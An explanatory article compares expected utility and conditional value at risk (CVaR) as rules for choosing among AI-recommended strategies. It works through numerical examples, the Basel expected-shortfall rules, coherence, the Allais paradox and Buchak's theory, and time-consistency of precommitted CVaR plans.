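# CVaR and expected utility as rules for choosing among AI-recommended strategies

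## The choice problem and the two kinds of rule

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result of each option is uncertain. Its prevailing rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Another family of rules ranks options by how badly they can turn out. The best known of these uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction of all cases. Bank regulators base capital requirements on CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, and machine-learning researchers now propose it for choosing among options that an AI system has scored. Given the same predictions, expected utility and CVaR can rank two options in opposite orders.

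### From a situation to a recommendation

Suppose a retailer asks an AI system how much stock to order for next month. The system uses recent sales, prices and the season to list a few strategies. For each strategy, it predicts a distribution of outcomes, meaning the possible results and their probabilities. A selection rule turns those distributions into one recommendation, which a manager accepts, changes or overrides. *TRUST-ESD* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for business decisions that covers all these steps. The steps before the selection rule concern what will happen, but the choice of rule determines which risks are worth taking, so two managers who trust the same predictions can still want different rules.

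*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes the problem in terms of a hidden state, such as next month's demand, and an observation, such as last month's sales. The decision maker sees only the observation, picks an action once, and receives a utility that depends on both the action and the state. The available actions may include abstention, which passes the case to a person or a larger model, and "safe" actions, which have a guaranteed result under any state that fits the observation. Abstention also needs a score, either a fixed penalty or the utility of whatever the person eventually does.

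### The basic terms

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is to the decision maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes someone setting out on a long walk who scores being dry with free hands at 10, being dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, and being wet at 0. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of such scores. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so the walker should take it.

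The same article then rescores the three outcomes as 8, 4 and 2. Their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The spacing between utilities therefore matters as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes the recommendation, but stretching one part of the scale can. An AI system whose scores only rank outcomes correctly does not provide enough information for an expected-utility recommendation.

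A quantile is a cut-off in a ranked list. Suppose a café owner ranks her last hundred days by takings. She took at least 400 on ninety of them, and exactly 400 on the worst of those ninety, so 400 is her 0.1-quantile. Value at risk (VaR) is this cut-off used as a measure of risk. With a tail share β of 0.1 (the worst tenth of outcomes), her VaR is 400, meaning that she took 400 or more on nine days in ten. CVaR is the average over the other ten days. If those days averaged 150, her CVaR is 150.

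If a burst pipe turns one of those ten days from an ordinary bad day of 150 into a loss of 2,000, the VaR stays at 400 but the CVaR drops to −65. Simeone draws the same distinction for AI systems: a VaR guarantee limits how often things go wrong but doesn't indicate how badly.

A higher CVaR is better when it is calculated from utilities, but worse in finance and much of machine learning, where it is calculated from losses.

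Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is also calibrated, as Simeone points out in more general terms, but she doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Calibration still gives the expected-utility rule a guarantee. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that, with calibrated forecasts, acting as if each forecast were true yields at least as much expected utility as any other policy that uses only the forecasts.

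### Three strategies and two ways of being cautious

The rules can lead to different choices even in a small example. Strategy A pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Strategy B pays 60 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Strategy C pays 45 for certain. The average payoffs are 70 for A, 56 for B and 45 for C, so anyone who chooses by average payoff picks A and accepts a one-in-ten chance of losing 200.

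A person who dislikes that prospect can object to either of two parts of expected utility theory. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", the principle that an option is worth its probability-weighted average utility. A cautious person can change the utility function and keep the averaging, or keep the utilities and replace the averaging.

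The first approach dates from a Latin paper of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). Bernoulli argued that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Utility is then the logarithm of wealth, a concave curve that rises less and less steeply, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. To find the certain amount worth as much as a gamble, Bernoulli added each payoff to the starting wealth, raised each sum to the number of ways that payoff can occur, multiplied the results, took the root whose degree is the total number of ways, and subtracted the starting wealth.

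For someone who starts with 250, strategy A leads to 350 with probability 0.9 and to 50 with probability 0.1. The tenth root of 350⁹ × 50 is about 288, so A is worth as much as a certain gain of about 38. The same steps give about 56 for B, and C is worth 45. Expected utility alone now ranks B first and A last.

Under log utility, the choice depends on how large the stakes are relative to the decision maker's wealth. With a starting wealth of 1,000, A is worth about 66 and ranks first again; the switch happens at a wealth of just under 400. At a wealth of 200, A could leave the person with nothing, so log utility excludes it no matter how large the possible gain. Bernoulli worked through a similar commercial case. A Petersburg merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost, and the cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles. His average loss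 without insurance is only 500 rubles, so he would never insure if he went by the average alone. By Bernoulli's calculation, he should insure only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles.

The second approach leaves the payoffs unchanged and averages only the worst of them. Over the worst tenth of cases, A averages −200, B 20 and C 45, so CVaR with a tail share of 0.1 picks C.

| Strategy | Payoff, probability 0.9 | Payoff, probability 0.1 | Average payoff | Certain worth, log utility, wealth 250 | Certain worth, log utility, wealth 1,000 | Average of worst tenth |
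|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −200 | 70 | 38 | 66 | −200 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The same predictions therefore support three different recommendations. The two cautious rules, CVaR and log utility, also depend on different things. Starting wealth doesn't affect the CVaR ranking of these payoffs, because adding the same sum to every payoff raises all three tail averages equally. At this tail share, CVaR also doesn't count the extra 15 that B pays over C nine times out of ten. Log utility does count it, so for a person with 250 it favors B despite B's small risk, but ranks A lower because of A's large risk.

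### A confusion of names

Many AI papers use "expected utility" to mean just the plain average. Kiyani and colleagues treat "expectation maximizing" and "risk neutral" as synonyms, where risk-neutral means valuing a gamble at its plain average. That is correct when the gamble is measured in utility, but a person who maximizes expected utility need not be risk-neutral about money, as the example of the person with log utility and 250 in the bank shows. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of risk in automatic control, instead lists expected utility with a curved utility function among the risk-averse methods, beside quantiles and CVaR.

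TRUST-ESD uses the label even more loosely. Qiu and colleagues contrast their system with methods that select by "maximum expected utility", meaning the strategy with the highest predicted utility, and in their formulas predicted utility is a median. A median can leave out the very losses at issue. Strategy A has a median payoff of 100, and it would still be 100 if the bad outcome were −2,000. So when a paper reports that a CVaR rule beat "maximum expected utility", the rule it beat was usually a plain average or something cruder. Such a result is not evidence against expected utility with a concave curve unless the comparison included it.

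### Why people propose downside rules for AI advice

The most common argument is that severe losses matter more than an average suggests. Kiyani and colleagues use the example of medicine, where a wrong treatment can cause serious complications or death, and a policy that maximizes the average will produce poor outcomes "with significant probability". Wang and Chapman object more generally that the average ignores every other feature of the distribution. A second argument is that predictions tend to be too optimistic. Simeone shows that when a strategy's average utility is estimated from a finite sample, the true value falls below the estimate about half the time once the sample is large, so the estimate can't support a guarantee. The last argument is that a reviewer needs to see the risk in order to question it. A manager who sees "A: 70" has nothing to question, but one who sees "A: 70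 on average, −200 in the worst tenth of cases" can ask where the −200 comes from and whether the firm could survive it. Prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of plausible outcomes, don't solve this problem by themselves because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, they give the user no quantitative assessment of risk.

These arguments are not equally strong. The argument from severe losses is strongest when the quantity being averaged is profit or some other convenient score. A utility function that already counted bankruptcy as a disaster would lower A's score without a new rule, as the logarithm did. The argument from overconfidence supports leaving a margin for error, but CVaR is calculated from the same predictions as the average and can share their faults. The argument that the reviewer needs a risk figure claims the least and is perhaps the hardest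 to dispute. A system could meet that need while still choosing by expected utility, by showing the CVaR next to its recommendation.

### From finance to machine learning

Measures of risk came to AI from finance, after long use in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave expected utility an axiomatic basis in 1944. In the 1950s Markowitz proposed that investors weigh a portfolio's average return against its variance. Variance counts an unexpected windfall as heavily as an unexpected loss, which makes it an awkward measure of danger. Quantile measures such as VaR avoid this because they depend on only one end of the distribution. CVaR came later. Researchers began to optimise it only in the early 2000s, mostly in operations research and financial engineering, according to *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse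 Performance Criteria* (2021).

Banking rules followed when the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its market risk framework. It made the change to capture "tail risk" and keep banks adequately capitalised under market stress, and kept expected shortfall in its later standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*.

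Wang and Chapman credit Heger with bringing expected utility, mean-variance and a relative of VaR into machine learning in 1994. Attempts to combine risk measures with guarantees about a model's predictions are recent. Kiyani and colleagues did this for VaR in 2025. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) extends the approach to CVaR, which it describes as the more conservative of the two objectives.

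*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) starts from the mathematical identity that CVaR equals the worst expected result over a set of probability distributions around the predicted one. Read this way, a CVaR rule also hedges against wrong probabilities. The paper uses the identity to build a family of rules with two adjustable settings, ranging from the plain average to pure worst-case choice, with CVaR in between.

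## How CVaR ranks strategies

Averaging the worst β share of outcomes is easy with a list of a hundred days' takings and β at 0.1, because the worst tenth is the ten worst days. Predicted distributions are often harder to handle because they can put a large probability on a single outcome. The boundary of the tail can then fall within that outcome's probability, and a formula that doesn't account for this gives the wrong answer.

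### The exact definition

Strategy A pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 otherwise. Suppose these payoffs are utilities and β is 0.2. The −200 outcomes make up only half of the worst fifth of cases, and outcomes of 100 make up the other half. The CVaR is therefore (0.1 × −200 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.2 = −50.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that does this for any distribution with a finite average. Write U for the utility, P for probability and q for the β-quantile. Then

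CVaR = (1/β) × [ S + q × (β − P(U ≤ q)) ]

where S is the sum of every utility up to and including q, each multiplied by its probability. S can cover more than a β share of cases, and the second term subtracts the excess. For strategy A, q is 100, so S covers both outcomes and comes to 70. The second term is 100 × (0.2 − 1) = −80, and (70 − 80) / 0.2 = −50.

Shorter definitions are common and can give badly wrong values. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) describes expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. For strategy A at β = 0.2, the VaR is 100 and the only worse outcome is −200, so this definition gives −200. Averaging all outcomes at or below the VaR instead gives 70, which is A's plain average. Both definitions agree with the full formula when the distribution is continuous, meaning that no single outcome has a positive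 probability. When an AI system predicts a handful of scenarios with a probability for each, the full formula is necessary.

CVaR is also the average of the VaRs at every tail share from 0 up to β, so it is never higher than VaR at the same β, never falls as β grows, and equals the plain average when β reaches 1. CVaR also changes continuously with β, whereas VaR can jump. Strategy A's VaR is −200 for any β below 0.1 and 100 from 0.1 upward, so moving β from 0.09 to 0.11 would raise its VaR by 300 but its CVaR only from −200 to about −173.

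Finance papers usually work with losses and a confidence level of 1 − β, so they would report strategy A's CVaR as 50 at 80% confidence. Mistaking a 95% confidence level for a tail share of 0.95 would turn a very cautious rule into one close to the plain average.

### Calculating it

The definition requires the quantile first and the tail average second. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to get both at once. On the utility side, their formula is

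CVaR = the maximum over t of [ t − (1/β) × the average shortfall below t ]

The shortfall is t − U when the outcome U is below the target t, and zero otherwise. Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term, but it also adds 1 to the shortfall in every case that already misses the target. The formula divides the average shortfall by β, so raising t increases the value of the expression as long as the probability of missing the target is below β. The best target is therefore the β-quantile, which is the VaR, and the value of the expression there is the CVaR. For strategy A at β = 0.2, the best target is 100. The outcome misses it by 300 with probability 0.1, so the average shortfall is 0.1 × 300 = 30 and the CVaR is 100 − 30/0.2 = −50.

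Simulated outcomes can replace exact probabilities. Suppose an AI system simulates ten months under one strategy and gets profits of −40, −10, 5, 12, 20, 24, 30, 33, 41 and 55. With β at 0.25, the tail contains the worst 2.5 months. The VaR is 5, since eight of the ten months reach 5 but only seven reach 12. The shortfalls below 5 are 45 and 15, and their sum divided by 2.5 is 24, so the CVaR is 5 − 24 = −19. Averaging the profits in the tail directly gives the same answer, (−40 − 10 + 0.5 × 5) / 2.5 = −19.

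With many simulations, the half month hardly matters. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, sort the sample, round the number of tail cases down to a whole number, and average that many of the lowest outcomes. In their later paper, they prove that this average converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample VaR never settles. Strategy A at β = 0.1 is an example. Its estimated VaR is 100 whenever fewer than a tenth of the simulations have ended at −200, and −200 otherwise, so it keeps switching however long the simulation runs. The tail average still settles at −200, though it is noisy in small samples.

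With only three strategies, one can calculate each tail average and compare them. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is more useful when the options form a continuum, such as every possible way of dividing a budget among fifty products. They proved that searching over the budget and the target t together finds the budget with the best CVaR. If profit is linear in the amounts spent, the search becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve even when it is very large. The program has an extra variable for each simulation's shortfall, which must be at least zero and at least t minus that simulation's profit. It maximizes t minus 1/(nβ) times the sum of these variables, where n is the number of simulations.

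In this CVaR problem, a solution that no nearby change can improve is the best overall. VaR calculated from scenarios can have several local optima, so a search may stop at a poor one. The 1999 paper assumed continuous distributions for simplicity. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the method to discrete distributions because many applications use scenarios and finite samples.

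Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if returns are normally distributed and the investor's minimum average return is a binding constraint, the portfolio with the best CVaR also has the lowest variance. The same holds for VaR when the tail share is at most one half. They used this result to test their method against the minimum-variance solution for a portfolio of large US stocks, small US stocks and government bonds. CVaR and variance rank strategies differently when the possible results are lopsided, as strategy A's are.

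### The three strategies again

Strategy B pays 60 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, and strategy C pays 45 for certain. For any β of at least 0.1, the definition reduces to

- A: 100 − 30/β
- B: 60 − 4/β
- C: 45

Below 0.1, the tail contains only the worst outcome of each strategy, so the values stay at −200, 20 and 45.

| Tail share β | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | CVaR picks | VaR picks |
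|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −200 | 20 | 45 | C | C |
| 0.2 | −50 | 40 | 45 | C | A |
| 0.3 | 0 | 47 | 45 | B | A |
| 0.5 | 40 | 52 | 45 | B | A |
| 0.7 | 57 | 54 | 45 | A | A |
| 1 | 70 | 56 | 45 | A | – |

C has the highest CVaR for β below about 0.27, B from there up to 0.65, and A above that. A user who wants "a cautious recommendation" without naming a tail share could therefore get any of the three, so it matters who sets β.

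As β rises, the VaR rule switches from C to A without ever picking B. At β = 0.2 the VaRs of A, B and C are 100, 60 and 45, so the rule recommends A, the only strategy that can lose money. This happens because A's chance of losing 200 is one in ten, which is less than the one in five the rule allows.

### CVaR as a worst average

CVaR is also the lowest average an opponent could give a strategy by changing the predicted probabilities, if the opponent can't raise any outcome's probability to more than 1/β times its original value. Mathematicians call this the dual form of CVaR.

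The opponent does best by multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes by 1/β, starting with the worst, until they add up to 1. Any remaining outcomes get probability 0. At β = 0.2, the opponent can multiply a probability by at most 5. It raises the chance of A's −200 from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 for the 100, for an average of −50. The same change to B gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. C has only one outcome, so the opponent can't change its average. These averages are the CVaRs in the table.

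This is why CVaR offers some protection against a misjudged distribution. Suppose an AI system is right about A's two possible payoffs but wrong about their probabilities. A's true average is still at least −50 as long as the true chance of −200 is no more than 0.5. In general, a strategy's true average is at least its CVaR if no outcome is more than 1/β times as likely as the system predicted.

The condition does not allow for some of the worst errors. If an outcome has a predicted probability of zero, the condition holds it at zero, since five times zero is zero. Suppose strategy C is a supply contract, and the system's model leaves out the possibility that the supplier goes bankrupt. C's predicted payoff is then 45 for certain, so its CVaR is 45 at every tail share. A CVaR rule can therefore favor a strategy whose dangers the system overlooked, and at β = 0.2 it would choose C over B because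 the model includes B's risk but omits C's.

CVaR handles rare outcomes only slightly better. If the system gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000, then at β = 0.2 the opponent can raise it to at most 1 in 200, so the guarantee doesn't cover a true probability of 1 in 50. A smaller β widens the protection but makes the rule more pessimistic about strategies whose probabilities the system estimated well. The factor of 1/β is the same for a coin toss and a guess about a new market, so CVaR doesn't distinguish between risks that people understand and those they don't.

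### Coherence

In 1997 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that any sensible measure of risk should meet. A measure that meets all four is "coherent". For a utility-side score, where higher is better, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: a strategy with no outcome below zero has a score of at least zero.
- Sub-additivity: combining two strategies gives a score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores. (The name comes from the loss side, where the combined risk is at most the sum.)
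- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score.

CVaR meets all four. VaR meets the other three but fails sub-additivity, which is the condition that rewards diversification.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show the failure with two bonds that never default together. With illustrative numbers added to their example, each bond loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing, and β is 0.05. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0, because its chance of default is below 5%. The pair has an 8% chance of losing 100, so its VaR is −100. Two bonds that each look riskless under VaR therefore look risky when combined. The CVaR of each bond is −80, because defaults make up four fifths of its worst 5% of outcomes. The pair has a CVaR of −100, which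 is better than the sum of −160.

A sample of monthly results is the easiest way to see why CVaR always passes this test. In the ten worst months for two strategies combined, neither strategy can have done worse on average than in its own ten worst months. The combined tail average is therefore at least the sum of the separate ones. No such argument works for VaR, because it depends on a single cut-off instead of an average.

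In their 2001 paper, Acerbi and Tasche refused to call VaR a measure of risk and compared using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. Their practical example was a bank with several branches. A regulator wants to know that if each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the whole bank does too, and VaR can't guarantee that. The same concern applies to a company that lets an AI system choose a strategy separately for each of its shops. It matters less to someone choosing one strategy from a list, because they aren't adding separate risks together.

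Positive homogeneity is also disputable. If a business could easily absorb a loss of 200 but would fail after losing 400, doubling the gamble more than doubles the harm. CVaR reflects this only if the utilities already do. Coherence also doesn't make a measure rational by the standards of expected utility theory, since CVaR is coherent but violates that theory's independence axiom.

### Other measures of downside risk

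CVaR gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail. A common remedy is to mix it with the plain average, as in (1 − λ) × average + λ × CVaR, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose in addition to β. With β at 0.1, this mixture ranks A first when λ is below about 0.06, B first when λ is between about 0.06 and 0.31, and C first above that.

Spectral measures generalize this idea. Each is a weighted average of the outcomes, with weights assigned by position from worst to best. The weights average 1 and never increase as the outcomes improve. CVaR gives a weight of 1/β inside the tail and zero elsewhere, while the plain average gives a weight of 1 everywhere. A simple intermediate choice is a weight that falls in a straight line from 2 for the worst position to 0 for the best, which values a strategy at the average of the worse of two independent attempts. Two attempts at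 A include at least one −200 with probability 0.19, so A scores 0.19 × −200 + 0.81 × 100 = 43. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) cite a theorem by Kusuoka in which CVaR is the main building block of the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution.

The entropic measure scores a strategy as −(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θU)), where a larger θ means more caution. The score is the guaranteed amount that someone with an exponential utility function would value as much as the gamble, so ranking by it is a form of expected utility. It takes every outcome into account but gives exponentially more weight to bad ones. Strategy A ranks first when θ is 0.001, B when it is 0.01, and C when it is 0.1.

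The entropic measure isn't coherent, because the value it assigns to a gamble doesn't scale in proportion to the stakes. At θ = 0.01, A is worth about −7, but doubling its payoffs lowers that to about −172. CVaR at β = 0.2 goes from −50 to −100. For a decision maker who could absorb the smaller loss but not the larger one, the entropic measure is arguably better. θ also depends on the units, so a system that switches from dollars to cents needs a new θ but can keep the same β.

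The last alternative is to look only at the worst possible outcome, which CVaR approaches as β shrinks toward zero. This rule is coherent and needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody trusts them. But it lets a one-in-a-million accident outweigh everything else, and it can't compare strategies whose predicted losses have no limit, as with a normal distribution.

| Measure | A | B | C | Picks | Coherent |
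|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, β = 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 45 | A | No |
| CVaR, β = 0.2 | −50 | 40 | 45 | C | Yes |
| Average and CVaR mixed, β = 0.1, λ = 0.2 | 16 | 49 | 45 | B | Yes |
| Spectral, straight-line weights | 43 | 52 | 45 | B | Yes |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | −7 | 55 | 45 | B | No |
| Worst case | −200 | 20 | 45 | C | Yes |

At these settings, the three measures that weigh bad outcomes heavily but still count good ones all rank B first. They too would rank C first if λ or θ were large enough, or if the spectral weights were concentrated enough on the worst outcomes.

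### The Basel Committee's change from VaR

The largest official adoption of CVaR is in banking. The Basel Committee's original market risk framework of 1996 based capital requirements on VaR for banks that used their own models. In July 2009, after heavy trading losses in the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Committee added a second requirement based on VaR in stressed markets. It then began a fundamental review, and its revised standard of January 2016 replaced VaR with CVaR, under the name expected shortfall.

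The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) sets out the reasons. Both versions of VaR ignored losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks "perverse incentives" to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose a great deal in rare ones. Strategy A presents the same problem on a small scale under a VaR rule at β = 0.2. The note's list of VaR's weaknesses does not include mathematicians' main complaint, VaR's failure to be sub-additive. It also raises the opposite concern, that banks' models had given too much credit for diversification because they relied on pre-crisis correlations that then disappeared.

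The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* currently requires a bank to calculate expected shortfall every day, for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses its own models, at a confidence level of 97.5%, or a tail share of 0.025. For normally distributed losses, this is almost the same as VaR at 99%. By the formulas of Rockafellar and Uryasev, expected shortfall is then about 2.34 standard deviations above the average loss, and VaR is about 2.33. The difference becomes large when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

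The Committee also requires banks to calibrate the new measure to the twelve months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, using a record that goes back at least to 2007. This partly addresses the weakness in the dual form. Reweighting the outcomes of a calm year can't add a crash that didn't happen that year, so the rule makes banks include data from a bad year.

Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* to expected shortfall reported that regulators proposed keeping VaR for back-testing, which means comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened. VaR forecasts are easier to check because this only requires counting how often losses exceed them, while checking expected shortfall requires averaging the sizes of those losses, which are rare.

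The Committee estimated that its amended framework would raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% on average compared with the rules of 2009–10, but that figure covers the whole package, not just the switch from VaR to expected shortfall. The rules use expected shortfall to set how much capital a bank must hold against its positions, but the bank chooses those positions. The rules are therefore good evidence that regulators found VaR inadequate for measuring extreme losses, but much weaker evidence that anyone should choose strategies by CVaR.

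## The case for expected utility against CVaR, and the replies

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from four conditions on a person's preferences. CVaR meets three of them but violates the fourth, independence. As a result, someone who chooses by CVaR can make a plan and later want to drop it, or can take the safe option a hundred times when choosing the riskier one each time would almost certainly have left her better off. Some philosophers and economists reply that independence is too strict, and others propose ways to reduce these problems.

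### The axiom that CVaR breaks

The conditions apply to lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them in roughly this form:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L1 is at least as good as L2, and L2 at least as good as L3, then L1 is at least as good as L3.
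- Continuity: if L2 ranks between L1 and L3, some mixture of L1 and L3 is exactly as good as L2.
- Independence: L1 is at least as good as L2 exactly when "L1 with probability p, otherwise L3" is at least as good as "L2 with probability p, otherwise L3".

Anyone whose preferences meet all four chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

CVaR assigns every strategy a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. It is also continuous, because a small change in the probabilities changes it only slightly. But it violates independence, as strategies B and C show. At a tail share of 0.2, C has a CVaR of 45 and B has 40. Now suppose a fair coin toss pays 1,000 on heads and the chosen strategy's payoff on tails. With B, the worst fifth of all cases contains the 5% that pay 20 and another 15% that pay 60, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 60) / 0.2 = 50. With C it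 is still 45, so giving both options the same chance of the same prize has reversed their order, which independence does not allow.

This happens because the prize removes the heads cases from the worst fifth. Tails makes up half of all cases, so the worst fifth overall is the worst two fifths of the tails cases. CVaR therefore compares the strategies as it would at a tail share of 0.4, where B scores 50. If heads meant a loss of 1,000 instead, the worst fifth would contain only heads cases, and every strategy would score −1,000, even one that lost 500 on tails. Expected utility keeps the original order in both versions, because the coin halves each strategy's expected utility and then adds the same amount to all of them.

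The intuition behind independence is that the prize for heads shouldn't affect the person's choice, because it is the same whichever strategy she picks, and she can no longer win it once tails comes up.

### Allais, Buchak and Yaari

Many people nevertheless violate the independence axiom. Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In one choice, a person can take a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million. In another, she can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second.

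If each choice is a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, its two options differ on only eleven. On ten of these, the riskier option pays $5 million instead of $1 million, and on one it pays nothing instead of $1 million. The other 89 tickets pay nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second, whichever option the person takes. Independence requires her to ignore those 89 tickets, so no utility function fits both preferences.

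Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Lara Buchak's 2013 book, lists three responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. A redescription might count winning nothing after giving up a certain million as "nothing, with regret", which is worse than just winning nothing. Buchak rejects expected utility theory in favor of risk-weighted expected utility. Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each further gain in utility multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak usually uses r(p) = p² as her example of a cautious person. With that weight, B scores 20 + 0.81 × 40 = 52, and each of the three strategies gets the same score as it does under the spectral measure with straight-line weights.

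CVaR also fits this formula, with an r that is zero up to a probability of 1 − β and then rises linearly to 1. At β = 0.2, r(0.9) is 0.5, so B scores 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A defender of CVaR can therefore use Buchak's general argument that people may differ in how much weight they give worse outcomes, even when they agree on utilities and probabilities.

The Allais preferences don't support CVaR, however. At any tail share up to 0.9, the 10% chance of $5 million has a CVaR of zero, so CVaR never strictly prefers it to the 11% chance of $1 million. Above 0.9, CVaR prefers the riskier option in the first choice exactly when it prefers the riskier option in the second. Changing the utility function changes neither result. Buchak's p² produces both Allais preferences if utility is the square root of money. So does a rule that gives a weight of 0.9 to CVaR at β = 0.2 and a weight of 0.1 to the expected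 dollar payoff. The Allais case is a reason to relax independence, but it favors rules that still count the good outcomes.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Buchak's theory describes rational choice. Pettigrew and Briggs argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational, and Briggs added that Buchak's theory takes away a useful way of simplifying decisions. Buchak holds in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that these arguments fail, and she defends her treatment of the Allais preferences in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Thoma and Weisberg dispute that defense in *No escape from Allais* (2019). They maintain that the theory applies only when a decision's description includes everything that matters to the person, and that under such a description it has trouble producing the usual Allais preferences.

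Yaari's dual theory of 1987 replaces independence with a condition about mixing payoffs instead of probabilities. If a person prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it after combining each with the same third gamble, provided all three rise and fall together. Suppose a firm puts half its budget into B or C and the other half into a project that pays 1,000 whenever B pays 60 and nothing whenever B pays 20. At β = 0.2, the combination with B scores 270 and the combination with C scores 272.5, so C stays ahead. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) places CVaR in the family of risk measures that inherit the dual theory's axioms. CVaR therefore has its own consistency condition, which answers the charge that it is just a convenient formula. Yaari's condition doesn't cover the coin toss, though, and the toss causes more trouble when the person can choose again after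 seeing the result.

### A plan that CVaR abandons

Suppose a manager will learn the result of the toss before she commits to a strategy. Before the toss, the plan "B if tails" has a CVaR of 50 and "C if tails" has a CVaR of 45, so she plans on B. Once tails has come up, B has a CVaR of 40 and C has a CVaR of 45, so she switches to C, even though she has learned nothing new about either strategy.

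Changing her mind like this can cost her money. Before the toss, she would pay up to 5 to commit herself to B. After tails, she would pay up to 5 to get out of it. Suppose each payment is 4 and she doesn't foresee the second. If the coin lands tails, she ends up with C minus 8, which is 37, when she could have had 45 by paying nothing.

Gagne and Dayan give a similar example. An agent reaches a second stage with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 2. At the second stage, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At β = 0.1, the CVaR from the start is 0.7 for a plan to gamble and 0 for a plan to take the 0. At the second stage, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so the agent abandons its plan to gamble. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) uses an example with the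 same numbers expressed as costs.

Coache and colleagues call a risk measure time-consistent if it never produces this kind of reversal. Under such a measure, if two prospects are identical until some later date, and the first will look at least as good as the second on that date whatever happens, then the first must also look at least as good now. A retailer needs this property if it follows a six-month plan and consults the AI system again each month, but not if it places a single order and never revisits it.

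### Committing to the first plan

One remedy is to choose the whole plan at the start and stick to it, which Gagne and Dayan call precommitted CVaR. To stay on the plan, the manager updates her tail share after each event. After tails, it becomes 0.4, because that is the share of tails cases that were in the original worst fifth. With that tail share, B scores 50 and C scores 45, so she chooses B. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the tail share rises from 0.1 to 1, so the agent chooses by plain average at the second stage.

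Bad luck therefore makes a precommitted agent bolder. Gagne and Dayan simulated agents on a grid where the reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Moving right also carries twice the risk of slipping downward. With a starting tail share of 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row, where an agent starting with the same tail share would head left.

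Good luck has the opposite effect. The companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), simulates a precommitted agent that takes a risky route past a lava pit early on and then keeps further away from it. A person reviewing such an agent's advice halfway through could find it reckless or timid, and would need to know the history to understand it.

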